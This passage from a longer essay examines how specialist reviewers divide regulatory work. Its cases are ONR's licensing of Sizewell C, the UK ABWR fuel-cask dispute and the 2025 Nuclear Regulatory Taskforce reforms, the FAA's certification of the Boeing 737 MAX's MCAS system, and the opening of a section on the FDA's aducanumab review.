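### The reassessment

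The government invested in November 2022, and a new interim agreement gave the future licensee control of the key policies. ONR was satisfied with the agreement by February 2023. The company bought the land on 25 March 2024. Part of the land lay within Sizewell B's licensed site, so ONR also had to consent to the sale.

*Proportionate reassessment of an application by Sizewell C Limited* (2024), ONR's second project assessment report, describes which subjects ONR reopened besides the two problems. The civil engineering inspector confirmed that the 2022 conclusions still held, but the organisational capability inspectors found that the quality department had since run short of staff, which had delayed its planned work. They raised seven new regulatory issues on quality, training and the oversight of contractors, and the company resolved them all before the licence decision. A favourable judgement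 on an organisation goes out of date sooner than one on the ground under a site, because the ground changes little in two years, while a growing company can lose people or fall behind its plans.

The investment also raised a question about ownership, because DESNZ, the energy department, now owned most of the holding company but had no nuclear expertise of its own. ONR said ownership was not a concern as long as the board was competent and the licensee kept full control of safety and security. It cited Sellafield Ltd as an example of a state-owned licensee. Crown bodies are exempt from nuclear licensing, but Sizewell C Ltd is a private limited company, so the law applied to it in full.

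This is a reasonable test, because it concerns control and can be applied to any owner. The evidence about the company's finances was weaker. ONR does not assess an applicant's finances, and in April 2024 it relied on DESNZ's assurance that the company should have adequate funds for its first duties as a licensee. DESNZ was well placed to know, but it was also the company's largest indirect shareholder. The permanent shareholders' agreement was still a draft, so ONR based its decision to grant the licence on the interim agreement and on its confidence in how the draft was developing.

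### What the public security report leaves out

The security inspector assessed the company's site security plan, which covers physical, personnel and information security from construction through to operation. ONR's public account of this work, *NNB GenCo (SZC) application for site licence grant* (2023), is only a few pages long. It gives the scope, the documents and the conclusion that the plan met expectations and no immediate security concern prevented the grant of a licence. It does not give a rating or describe what the inspector sampled. The inspector refers to "shortfalls" that the company would address to an agreed timetable, but does not explain what they were, how many there were or how serious they were.

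ONR has an obvious reason for this, since describing a gap in a fence would help an intruder. A rating or count of the shortfalls would reveal much less and still let outsiders see whether the problems were minor.

The public decision therefore included the conclusion of the secret findings but not the reasons for it. The 2022 project assessment report repeats the conclusion and omits the shortfalls. It cites the security assessment under a different reference number from the published note, so a fuller internal version may exist. Before deciding on a licence, ONR's Chief Nuclear Inspector hears a presentation from the people responsible for the project assessment report and the major specialist reports, and can challenge any part of the findings. The public has to trust that this happened and that someone asked about security.

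ONR also published the favourable conclusion before it formally approved the plan in August 2022. This had no practical effect because the licence was still nearly two years away.

The shareholders' agreement had given the holding company, rather than the applicant, control of the applicant's security policies as well as its safety policies, but the public security note does not mention this. The organisational capability inspectors had coordinated with the security inspectors to avoid duplication, and may have agreed to handle this point.

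### Which reservations carried over

The organisational capability inspectors concluded that, because of the shareholders' agreement, the company had not developed its organisation sufficiently to hold a licence. ONR summarised their work in the project assessment report as showing that the company had developed its organisation sufficiently, except for the shareholders' agreement. It then recommended telling the company that its organisational capability was "suitable for licence granting", with the agreement as a separate matter to resolve.

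Both versions give the same facts and practical result, but with the emphasis reversed. The project assessment report also omits the specialists' ratings, so its readers could not tell that two of the assessments were red. ONR's version was arguably more useful to the company, which needed to know that most of its preparations were adequate. The specialists' version shows more clearly that one defect in governance can outweigh nine satisfactory topics.

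Outsiders cannot be sure that the published specialist reports have the same wording as the versions ONR summarised. ONR published the reports after a further review in April 2023, and it had updated at least one of them. The legal report was signed off on 1 July 2022 but refers to the government's investment that November. ONR also redacted the reports inconsistently. It removed the ownership diagram from the organisational capability report but left the main shareholder's 80% stake in the legal report.

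Other reservations fared differently:

| Specialist's reservation | In the 2022 project assessment report? | Position in April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding company controls key policies | Yes, as a bar to the licence | Resolved by the interim agreement |
| Company does not own the land | Yes, as a bar to the licence | Resolved by the purchase |
| Turbine fragments could hit Sizewell B | Yes, for later | Open |
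| Other hazards could spread to nearby buildings | No | Open |
| Ground conditions and settlement need more study | Only as "several areas" for further work | Five issues open |
| Head of internal nuclear assurance also heads licensing | No | Not mentioned |
| Shortfalls in the security plan | No | Plan approved, shortfalls not described |

The head of internal nuclear assurance, the team that challenges the company's own safety decisions, was also responsible for obtaining the licence. The inspectors called this a potential conflict and noted the team's heavy workload. They still judged the team adequate for a project that planned no significant work before the final investment decision. But ONR was reassured by the same team's view that the company was ready for a licence, so the potential conflict deserved a mention to the Chief Nuclear Inspector.

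ONR could give a green rating while leaving some matters to be resolved later. Its *Electrical engineering assessment of an application by NNB Generation Company (SZC) Ltd* gave a green rating even though the inspector found that some of the evidence fell short of ONR's principles. The inspector supported the licence and raised a regulatory issue for the company to resolve afterwards.

Deferring a problem can also bring in disciplines that had no separate report in the licence assessment. By 2024, ONR's discussions of the turbine involved specialists in structural integrity, control and instrumentation, and probabilistic safety analysis, alongside those in internal hazards, civil engineering and mechanical engineering. The specialists saw nothing that would significantly undermine a future safety case, but the company still had considerable work to do.

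## The ABWR fuel pool dispute and the 2025 nuclear regulatory review

At Sizewell C, specialist inspectors were willing to support a licence while some of their questions remained open. The Prime Minister set up the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce in 2025 to review civil and defence nuclear regulation. It argues that regulators are often much less flexible than this and press for safety measures that cost far more than they are worth. One of its examples is a dispute over how to remove used fuel from the reactor building of the ABWR, a Japanese design.

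### A 21-metre drop

The UK ABWR is a boiling water reactor that Hitachi-GE took through Generic Design Assessment between 2013 and 2017. Its spent fuel pool is high in the reactor building, beside the top of the reactor, so operators can move used fuel into the pool under water, which cools the fuel and shields workers from radiation. After about ten years, operators would load the fuel into a canister inside a heavy transfer cask, and the building's overhead crane would lower the cask down a shaft called the hoist well. ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Mechanical Engineering* (2017) gives the distance as 21 metres.

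In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the head of the Taskforce, Fingleton (2025), describes what followed. Hitachi-GE argued that a raised pool was standard for this type of reactor and that international experience supported it. Some ONR inspectors disagreed and cited a 30 cm lift limit at Sizewell B as relevant good practice, although Sizewell B is a pressurised water reactor with a fundamentally different design. An inspector proposed alternatives that included dual lifting systems, major changes to the building, and ramps, one of which needed a 230 m structure. The Taskforce calls these ideas grossly disproportionate and says that some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but only after the challenge had taken significant time and money.

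The inspectors had a serious hazard to consider. A cask that fell 21 metres would hit the floor at about 20 metres per second, compared with 2.4 metres per second for one that fell 30 cm, and with 70 times as much energy. But a 30 cm limit is only useful in a building where the cask can get out without a long descent, so applying it to the ABWR amounted to asking for a different building.

### What ONR's documents show

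ONR put its challenge in writing on 6 July 2015, in a Regulatory Observation titled *Demonstration that adequate optioneering has been carried out*. "Optioneering" means comparing possible designs. ONR told Hitachi-GE to start with the safest practicable way of removing the fuel, and to move to the next safest only if it could show that the first was not reasonably practicable. It also wanted a record of the options Hitachi-GE rejected.

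This document doesn't mention Sizewell B or a 30 cm limit. But ONR did warn that where other designs achieved a higher standard, it would ask whether that standard was in effect good practice. An inspector taking this approach could easily have raised Sizewell B in a meeting. Sizewell B was also the obvious British comparison, because the country's first dry cask storage of spent fuel began there in 2017, according to ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Spent Fuel Interim Storage* (2017).

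Starting from the safest option may also explain the ramp. A cask on a ramp does not have to hang from a crane over a deep shaft. A ramp that descends 21 metres over 230 metres has a slope of about 1 in 11, which is plausible for a very heavily loaded vehicle. Under ONR's method, the designer has to consider such an option and explain why it is unreasonable, even if nobody expects to build it.

ONR and the Taskforce agree on the most important part of the outcome. ONR accepted that moving the pool, redesigning the building's structure or substantially changing the layout would be disproportionate. But the Taskforce leaves out the changes that Hitachi-GE made to the way the cask would travel. They included:

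- an impact limiter, which cushions a falling cask, across the whole landing area of the hoist well
- improvements to the crane and its lifting attachments
- a stand in the loading pit, so that the crane wouldn't have to carry an unsealed canister across the deck
- a deeper loading pit, with room for another impact limiter

The impact limiter in the hoist well was a substantial improvement, because the cask on its own would probably not have survived the full drop. ONR says the canister is designed to withstand a deceleration of up to 60 times gravity in a fall into the loading pit. If the same limit applied in the hoist well, even a perfect cushion would need at least 35 cm to stop the cask after a 21 m drop (21 m ÷ 60).

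Hitachi-GE thought the crane could achieve one failure in 10,000 demands. To illustrate, if operators lowered five casks a year, that would mean about one drop in 2,000 years. But a damaged cask could expose people outside the site to radiation, so it was reasonable for inspectors to ask what would happen if the crane failed. Hitachi-GE chose the stand after its own hazard study, so not all the improvements came from the inspectors.

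Hitachi-GE also considered a load follower, a device that would travel down with the cask and control it if the crane lost its grip. The company concluded that the impact limiter gave equivalent protection more simply and the cost of a load follower would be grossly disproportionate. ONR's mechanical engineering inspector agreed. A structural integrity inspector separately assessed whether the limiter would protect the cask.

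The Taskforce's complaint about time has some support. Hitachi-GE's *Resolution Plan for RO-ABWR-0056* set 30 September 2015 as the date for closing the matter. ONR's *Closure of Regulatory Observation* (2017) is dated 29 March 2017, eighteen months later. In the meantime, ONR made a second formal request, for an analysis of how far a future operator could alter the hoist well to suit a different export system. Hitachi-GE stated that this did not reopen the comparison of options, which ONR had already accepted. ONR closed the second request after three months.

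Hitachi-GE's inexperience with British safety cases may also have caused some of the delay. ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Management for Safety and Quality Assurance* (2017) describes the company's safety case writers as experienced nuclear engineers who did not know enough about writing one for Britain. The company hired British specialists to advise and train them. A designer new to the system would probably have needed longer to justify its choice of fuel route even if every inspector had been reasonable.

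What the inspectors said in meetings is hard to establish. The Taskforce gives no references for its case studies, partly because it wanted people to speak openly, so outsiders can't check who cited the 30 cm limit or how firmly. ONR wrote its reports after the dispute and had an interest in showing that its challenge had been useful. Both accounts could be largely true if one or more inspectors made unreasonable suggestions that ONR as an organisation did not insist on. Neither side has published what the dispute cost or how much risk the changes removed.

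### A remedy that created another risk

A different lift in the same building is a clearer example of the Taskforce's point that a safety measure can add risk. Before refuelling, workers must lift two large irradiated components, the steam dryer and the separator, out of the reactor while keeping enough water above them to block the radiation. Hitachi-GE originally relied on the crane operator's judgement to match the height of the hook to the water level. ONR objected, and Hitachi-GE proposed to automate the matching.

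Under the new method, however, the separator would hang over the open reactor for several hours while the water rose. This increased the time in which it could fall, so ONR objected again. Hitachi-GE finally decided to submerge the hook, as is now standard in the United States, which made the long wait unnecessary. Radiological protection inspectors then helped check how workers would decontaminate the wet equipment.

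ONR's request had therefore led to a design with a new hazard. ONR noticed because the mechanical engineering inspector was looking at dropped loads as well as radiation. If different people had assessed the two hazards without talking to each other, each might have accepted a design that was worse overall.

### Why specialists might ask for too much

Fingleton generalises from such cases, arguing that dutyholders and regulators concentrate on reducing risk locally and often neglect cost, delay and national priorities. According to the Taskforce, nobody has a view of risk as a whole, which results in "siloed local decisions". It adds that individual inspectors, or the outside experts they hire, may concentrate on minor details without considering what these mean for the project, and that disagreements often don't reach anyone senior enough to resolve them.

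A good logical argument supports this criticism. Suppose removing all risk of an accident is worth £10 million, and two specialists each propose an £8 million measure that would prevent nine in ten such accidents. Each specialist calculates a benefit of £9 million for £8 million. But once the operator has adopted the first measure, only £1 million of risk remains, so the second removes just £0.9 million of risk for another £8 million. Each calculation is correct on its own, but together they count most of the benefit twice.

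The fuel cask could have become a case of this kind, since a better crane, stronger attachments, an impact limiter and a load follower all protect against the same fall. But Hitachi-GE and ONR compared the last two and rejected the load follower. The formal request about the fuel route also listed ten technical areas besides the lead one, from civil engineering to human factors. This suggests that ONR considered how the safety measures fitted together.

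But nobody in this arrangement was responsible for the total cost. ONR lists fourteen interfaces between spent fuel storage and other subjects, including security, decommissioning and environmental protection, but none covers the whole project's cost or timetable. ALARP allows for cost, but inspectors normally apply it to one measure at a time. If twelve specialists each ask for a change that adds two weeks, each delay may be easy to justify, but together they add almost six months.

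The Taskforce also thinks that relevant good practice pushes standards upwards. When a new plant adopts a better measure, inspectors can cite it as good practice for the next plant, even if the risk is no greater than before. Falling costs can make the higher standard reasonable, but it becomes a problem when inspectors stop asking whether the measure suits the next plant.

Another of the Taskforce's examples is a radiation target. ONR's Basic Safety Objectives mark the level of risk below which further scrutiny would not be a reasonable use of inspectors' time. For members of the public near a plant in normal operation, the Objective is 0.02 millisieverts a year. ONR derived it by dividing a one-in-a-million annual risk of death, which the Health and Safety Executive regards as broadly acceptable, by an estimated 5% risk of fatal cancer for each sievert received. The result is 0.00002 sieverts,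 or 0.02 millisieverts.

The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, 135 times the Objective, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. The Taskforce considers the Objective far too strict. It also questions how well the 5% estimate holds at such low doses. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice underlies the estimate, acknowledges the uncertainty but considers the method the best available.

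Defenders of the Objectives say that inspectors use them to decide when to stop, and that they are not binding. The Taskforce answers that dutyholders and regulators treat them as targets. If so, the problem is how people use the Objectives, and specialists in one discipline could be following them faithfully without asking how much they add to the cost of a plant.

The government's 2022 review of ONR made a narrower criticism, that inspectors' autonomy and caution can lead to differences between them. Some inspectors may ask for too little rather than too much, but a company that does not know which inspector it will get has a reason to prepare for the strictest one.

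The same division of work can also make ONR too lenient, as it might have done with the UK EPR's risk model. The Taskforce says much less about this kind of error, which costs a developer less and may go unnoticed until an accident.

### Specialists, regulators and dutyholders

Several of the Taskforce's complaints are about the number of separate organisations that regulate a single site, not about specialists. At Winfrith, in Dorset, a licensed contractor spent four years removing asbestos from an old reactor under an approved plan. After a change of regulators, the approval was withdrawn and the site operator had to get its own asbestos licence as well. According to Fingleton, this did not change how the work was done, but it took twelve months and cost about £8.5 million, including the cost of postponing the next phase.

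Merging ONR's specialisms would not have prevented the Winfrith delay, and better coordination between regulators would not have stopped an ONR inspector from citing the wrong lift limit. The defence sector has both kinds of problem, because some sites answer to both ONR and a separate defence regulator that relies heavily on contractors for specialist advice.

Dutyholders cause some of the excess themselves. During the ABWR's design assessment, Hitachi-GE added fine filters to the ventilation of two areas of the plant. The Taskforce reports that this expensive change reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the limit for the public, 1 millisievert a year, the reduction is 0.0001 millisieverts a year, about an eight-hundredth of the dose from one transatlantic flight. Assuming a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, this lowers a person's annual risk by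 one in 200 million. The Taskforce uses the filters to illustrate how companies add safety measures because they expect this to be less trouble than arguing. It does not say that an inspector demanded them.

In another case, a dutyholder told the Taskforce that it had not adopted a modular manufacturing method that could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator wouldn't like it. The regulator said nobody had asked it about the method.

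### Replies to the criticism

The Taskforce itself makes some of the case for the regulators. Fingleton describes the sector's safety record as excellent, and most of the organisations the Taskforce consulted emphasised the credibility and trust UK regulators have at home and abroad. This trust matters in practice because people who live near a reactor rely on inspectors they will never meet. But a good record can't show that every measure was worth its cost, since a regulator that asked for twice as much as necessary might have an equally good one.

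Another reply is that the system depends on dutyholders to challenge inspectors, because dutyholders are responsible for the risk and know more about what a change would cost. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds and maintains Britain's nuclear warheads, pressed for a more proportionate approach to earthquake protection on a new facility. By the Taskforce's account, this saved about £94 million and nine months. Hitachi-GE also argued successfully for its layout.

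This reply is weaker when the dutyholder is new to Britain or short of time. A company may reasonably build a £1 million filter if it expects that arguing against the filter would delay the project for months and cost more. The inspector does not bear that cost. As the Taskforce points out, the system punishes regulators for failure and cannot reward them for success, so an inspector has little to gain personally from agreeing to less.

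The Taskforce's evidence also has limits. The government asked it to find ways to deliver nuclear projects faster without compromising safety, and it took the government's commitment to nuclear power as given. It mostly collected examples of regulators asking for too much. These examples show that the problem exists, but not how common it is compared with inspectors asking for too little.

Some people worried that reform would weaken ONR's independence. The Taskforce considered whether ONR should have a new parent department, heard objections to choosing one that promotes nuclear technology, and made no recommendation. The government nevertheless moved ONR's sponsorship to DESNZ, so ONR is now overseen by the department that wants reactors built.

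### What changed in 2026

ONR has responded to the criticism mostly in practical ways, by rewriting guidance and agreeing to work more closely with other regulators. The Taskforce's larger proposals concern the law and who makes the final decision.

| Reform | Stage | Effect on specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Lead regulator model | ONR announced arrangements in March 2026 | Little, because it coordinates separate regulators |
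| ONR policy on relevant good practice | New in 2026 | Direct, because it affects how they use precedents |
| Shorter guide to safety cases | In use since June 2026 | Small, because the standards are largely the same |
| New safety assessment principles | Consultation closed in September 2026, final version due in December | Direct, because they apply these principles |
| Internal challenge on important projects | Taskforce recommendation | Direct, because an outsider would question their caution |
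| New legal test of proportionality | Taskforce recommendation | Direct, because it changes when cost can outweigh risk |
| Commission for Nuclear Regulation | Taskforce recommendation, needs an Act of Parliament | Mainly coordinates regulators, but could overrule specialists |

The Taskforce wanted ONR to be the default lead regulator, coordinating the other regulators on a project. That might have prevented the repeated paperwork at Winfrith. It would have made little difference to the ABWR's fuel route, because the objection came from inside ONR.

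The policy on relevant good practice applies more directly to that dispute. It classes good practice as a regulatory concept, so an inspector could still mention Sizewell B's lift limit but would find it harder to present the limit as a requirement. ONR's 2015 request to Hitachi-GE already included the idea that good practice has to be relevant, so the policy's effect will depend on whether Heads of Profession and peer reviewers enforce it.

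The proposed legal test could have a larger effect. According to Fingleton, people in the industry take the present test of gross disproportion to mean a factor of ten for a plant at the Basic Safety Level and a factor of one at the Basic Safety Objective. A measure that cost £5 million and removed £1 million of risk would therefore be compulsory for a plant at the Basic Safety Level but not for one at the Basic Safety Objective.

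The Taskforce wants to replace the gross disproportion test with one of proportionality, which would consider the hazard, the number of people it might affect and whether the safety measure would prevent a desirable activity. It cites a Supreme Court judge, Lord Mance, who called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the law. Lawyers disagree about whether his comment is binding. The new test would give specialists less power to insist on expensive measures, but they would have to weigh more factors, including benefits outside their own discipline.

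The Commission would have five full-time members and take the final decision on major or contentious matters of safety, security, environmental protection and planning. ONR would keep everyday decisions about existing civil sites. The Taskforce set the end of 2027 as the target for creating the Commission. The headline of a 2026 article by Wangmo described the government as "slow walking" the reforms.

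The Commission is mainly meant to settle disputes between regulators, but a developer could also ask it to direct a regulator on how to handle an application. Hitachi-GE could have used this route to appeal against the judgement of ONR's inspectors. ONR's existing procedure for differences of opinion gives designers no right to appeal, because it only covers disputes among ONR's staff. The Chief Nuclear Inspector, who runs ONR, would normally preside over the Commission, and a deputy would step in for conflicts of interest.

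The Taskforce wanted ONR to introduce the internal challenge immediately, without waiting for an Act. The challenger could be a member of staff from outside the project team, whose views would accompany any dispute that was escalated. This person would look at the project as a whole, which no specialist has to do, and could ask whether two inspectors were requiring separate measures for the same reduction in risk. But the Taskforce asks the challenger only to question decisions that are too conservative, and does not ask them to look for ones that are too lenient.

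## The Boeing 737 MAX and a function no reviewer saw whole

The Taskforce complained that British nuclear specialists asked for too much, but specialists can also ask for too little, as those at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did when it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. By March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved flight control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Several groups at the FAA and Boeing knew something about how MCAS worked or what could go wrong with it, but no reviewer put this knowledge together.

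### What MCAS did

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX is its fourth generation. The MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, known as the angle of attack, was already steep. If this angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing added MCAS so that the MAX would handle like earlier 737s.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a 2019 report by the US accident investigation board, explains how the MCAS software worked. MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack. It then tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small movable wing at the tail, to lower the nose. The pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.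 The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down in normal flight.

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016, after test flights showed that the aircraft handled unacceptably near a stall, the company extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it more power to push the nose down.

On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times, and the pilots countered it each time until the last few. All 189 people aboard died. The day before, a different crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely after a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, told them to cut the electrical power to the stabiliser.

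Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Its sensors had disagreed by 59 degrees. After the first crash, the FAA had told pilots what a false reading could do and instructed them to cut power to the motor that moves the stabiliser. The Ethiopian crew appear to have done so, but the stabiliser was still holding the nose down, and the wheel for moving it by hand gets harder to turn as speed increases. The flight data suggest the power was back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS lowered the nose again. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the crash.

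### How FAA divided the work

FAA asked an international team to review how it had certified the flight controls. The team had 28 members from FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, under an independent chair. Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) contains its findings. Together with later inquiries by Congress and the Department of Transportation's inspector general, they show how unevenly knowledge of MCAS was spread:

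| Group | Its job | What it knew about MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| FAA flight-test staff | Judge how the aircraft handles | Knew Boeing had extended it to low speeds |
| FAA certification engineers | Check systems against the regulations | Key engineers did not know about the extension |
| FAA Aircraft Evaluation Group | Judge how airline crews will cope and what training they need | Too little to judge its effect in service |
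| FAA human factors specialists | Judge whether people can do what the design expects of them | Nobody had marked it for their attention |
| Boeing's authorised representatives | Approve work on FAA's behalf | Some knew that a test pilot had responded slowly |

The representatives in the last row were Boeing employees. Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work to manufacturers because this gives them access to far more engineers than they could employ. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people. The FAA office that oversaw it had 45, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. The FAA at first let Boeing accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans itself, and later handed over more of them. It also delegated the MCAS system safety documents, which it had originally kept.

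The review also separated old parts of the aircraft from new ones. Because the MAX was a version of an existing design, FAA's Changed Product Rule limited the review to the changes and the areas they affected. The rule did not cover the angle-of-attack sensor's effect on MCAS, because the sensor was not new and MCAS did not affect it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that FAA also cover "areas affecting a change".

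### What the international review found

The team found that Boeing's submissions had not evaluated MCAS "as a complete and integrated function". Many were revisions of documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them, and Boeing had reused parts of the old safety analysis without checking them enough. FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but the information went to "disconnected groups within the process".

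The team believed that if the FAA's technical staff had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a formal paper on it, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. The paper would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the control column to raise or lower the nose.

Boeing analysed combinations of failures across the whole aircraft, but for the angle-of-attack sensors it considered only the worst case, in which one failed and the other gave a false reading. Boeing had already rated that case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore missed a single false reading, a lesser fault that MCAS had made much more dangerous. Boeing kept the analysis as an internal document, although the European regulator had recommended submitting it.

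Boeing also took a number from one discipline and used it in another. The probability of one MCAS failure could be no more than one in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant flight conditions, so the system's own failure probability could be as high as one in 10,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure came from the FAA's guidance on flight tests. The team thought it was meant for choosing which tests to fly, not for calculating system safety.

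Boeing relied heavily on its chief pilot or test pilots to judge how changes affected the aircraft as a whole. Experienced pilots are a reasonable choice, but they would have needed a full account of MCAS, which the scattered documents did not provide.

### The four-second assumption

FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before they correct a fault, usually one second for recognising it and three for reacting. The delay is meant to represent a pilot who is not expecting the fault. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, manufacturers seem to have turned this instruction into a design assumption that airline pilots will respond correctly within four seconds. The team found no studies to support the figure. The three-second reaction time dates from decades ago, when crews watched the autopilot constantly.

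MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, and Boeing expected pilots to overcome that without trouble. In ten seconds the stabiliser would move about 2.7 degrees. The first MCAS movements on the two accident flights lasted ten and nine seconds.

Boeing had evidence that four seconds might be too short. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result "catastrophic", according to the *Final Committee Report* that Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote in 2020. Boeing did not give the FAA this result and was not required to.

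Boeing's hazard classification relied on the assumption that pilots would respond promptly. The company rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating determines how much protection a system needs, so if pilots were slower than Boeing assumed, the design requirements were too weak.

Boeing had checked the rating with pilots in a simulator, but the NTSB found that these tests reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the sensor fault that would cause it. On the accident flights, the same fault made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. The accident crews therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, with no obvious way to tell which came first, whereas the test pilots had only one. Boeing also concluded that repeated MCAS movements were no worse than one, because it assumed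 that pilots would fully correct each movement before the next began.

Boeing repeated the simulator evaluation after the 2016 change and kept the same rating. But the international team found no documented safety analysis of any software version later than the original high-speed one, although the certified aircraft used a version two revisions newer.

Several specialists could have challenged the four-second figure. The Aircraft Evaluation Group was formally responsible for judging assumptions about crew responses, but it did not know enough about MCAS. The certification engineers received a summary of the hazard assessment too late to influence the design, and Boeing recorded important assumptions only in internal documents. Even an engineer who had seen the figure might have accepted it, because it came from the FAA's own guidance.

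Human factors specialists were the most likely to question the guidance. A 2013 study by NASA researchers had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond than the guidance assumed, even when they expected the fault. But the FAA had very few such specialists, and nobody designed a human factors test for MCAS because nobody had identified it as a human factors matter.

### How much each cause explains

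The official inquiries do not apportion blame among withheld or outdated information, delegation, and the division of work by discipline, but their evidence makes it possible to partly separate the three.

Missing information explains much of why no reviewer saw MCAS whole. The Department of Transportation OIG (2020), the inspector general's office that audits FAA, compiled a timeline of the certification. It found that Boeing sent FAA no documents detailing the 2016 increase in MCAS's power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The House committee goes further than the OIG and accuses Boeing of a "culture of concealment". In a 2021 audit, the OIG concluded that FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the process had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

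However, FAA's flight-test staff did know about the change. Courthouse News quotes the timeline's finding that the certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training "were unaware of the revision to MCAS". This most seriously affected the pilots' manuals. Soon after the change, FAA let Boeing remove MCAS from them, and Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the official who approved the removal told investigators that he or she had not heard about the change. Better disclosure by Boeing would have helped, but FAA already had the information and failed to pass it on because its staff were divided by discipline.

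Delegation is harder to assess. The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if FAA oversight is adequate. It also believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. The House committee was more critical, finding that in 2016 one of Boeing's authorised representatives raised concerns about repeated MCAS movements and faulty sensor data, the two problems at the centre of both crashes. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the representative did not tell the FAA. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who replied said they felt undue pressure.

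The dangerous design and optimistic assumptions came from Boeing, so the division of the review by discipline mainly explains why FAA did not catch them. Ending delegation would not have been enough, because 24 engineers would have had to work from the same scattered and outdated documents. A joint meeting of FAA's flight-test, certification, training and human factors staff in mid-2016 would have taken very little effort and would probably have shown that they had different versions of MCAS in mind.

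ONR's rule that inspectors agree on their interfaces at the start of an assessment would not have been enough either. Boeing changed MCAS about four years after applying for certification, so a list of interfaces drawn up at the start would have been out of date. Specialists would have to review the list whenever the design changed.

### Changes since the crashes

Members of the international team recommended several ways to connect the separate reviews:

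- compulsory reviews of the whole aircraft, including its crew, during certification
- refusing any description of a function that is split among several documents
- agreement from all disciplines before a manufacturer removes a system from the pilots' manuals
- more human factors specialists at FAA

The reviews of the whole aircraft would resemble the cross-cutting assessment that ONR added for the UK EPR, but the FAA would have to plan them from the start.

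Before the MAX could fly again, the FAA required an alert for disagreement between the two sensors and new software to prevent false MCAS activation (FAA, *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*). It also appointed an independent team of safety, systems and flight-test experts to evaluate the new design (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). The team brought several disciplines together to examine one function, but only after everyone knew which function to examine.

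Even then, investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded, Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Human factors specialists are of limited use on a review if the manufacturer can influence their tests.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in 2020. In a statement from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2021), its chair, Peter DeFazio, promised to press FAA to implement the law "without delay". The inspector general's 2021 audit gives a more specific measure of progress on integrated review. FAA agreed to all 14 of its recommendations, but in June 2026 the inspector general still listed two as open. Both concern the gaps that hid MCAS. FAA had yet to update the Changed Product Rule to deal with new technology in old designs, and had yet to finish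 defining the Aircraft Evaluation Group's role in certification, including how it should document its approvals.

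## Aducanumab and disagreement among US drug reviewers

Unlike the FAA's specialists, who never compared what they knew about MCAS, specialists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) studied the same trials of an Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab, and reached opposite conclusions about whether it worked. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 for a reason it had never put to its outside advisers.

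### How FDA divides a drug application

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends FDA the results of animal studies and patient trials, along with details of how it makes the drug. FDA gives each part to a different discipline. Billy Dunn, then director of FDA's Office of Neuroscience, summarised the reviews of aducanumab in the memorandum that explains the decision. Dunn (2021) reports these recommendations:

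| Discipline | Main question | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Does the drug help patients? | Approve |
| Safety | What harm can it do? | No safety reason to refuse |
| Statistics | Do the trials show a real effect? | Do not approve |
| Clinical pharmacology | How does the dose affect the body and the disease? | Approve |
| Toxicology | What happened in animals? | Data adequate for approval |
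| Manufacturing | Can the company make a pure, consistent product? | Approve, with five points to follow up |

Only one discipline objected, but the toxicology, manufacturing and safety reviewers did not have to decide whether the drug slowed the disease. Of the three disciplines that did have to decide, one objected and two did not.

FDA normally appoints a cross-discipline team leader, usually from the clinical side, who coordinates the reviewers, combines their findings and recommends a decision. The job resembles that of ONR's lead inspector. A more senior signing official then makes the decision, gives reasons in writing and may overrule reviewers from any discipline. For aducanumab, the Office of Neuroscience had this authority, and Dunn was the last of four officials to sign the memorandum. He was therefore choosing between a clinical reviewer in his own office and a statistician from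 another.

### Two identical trials

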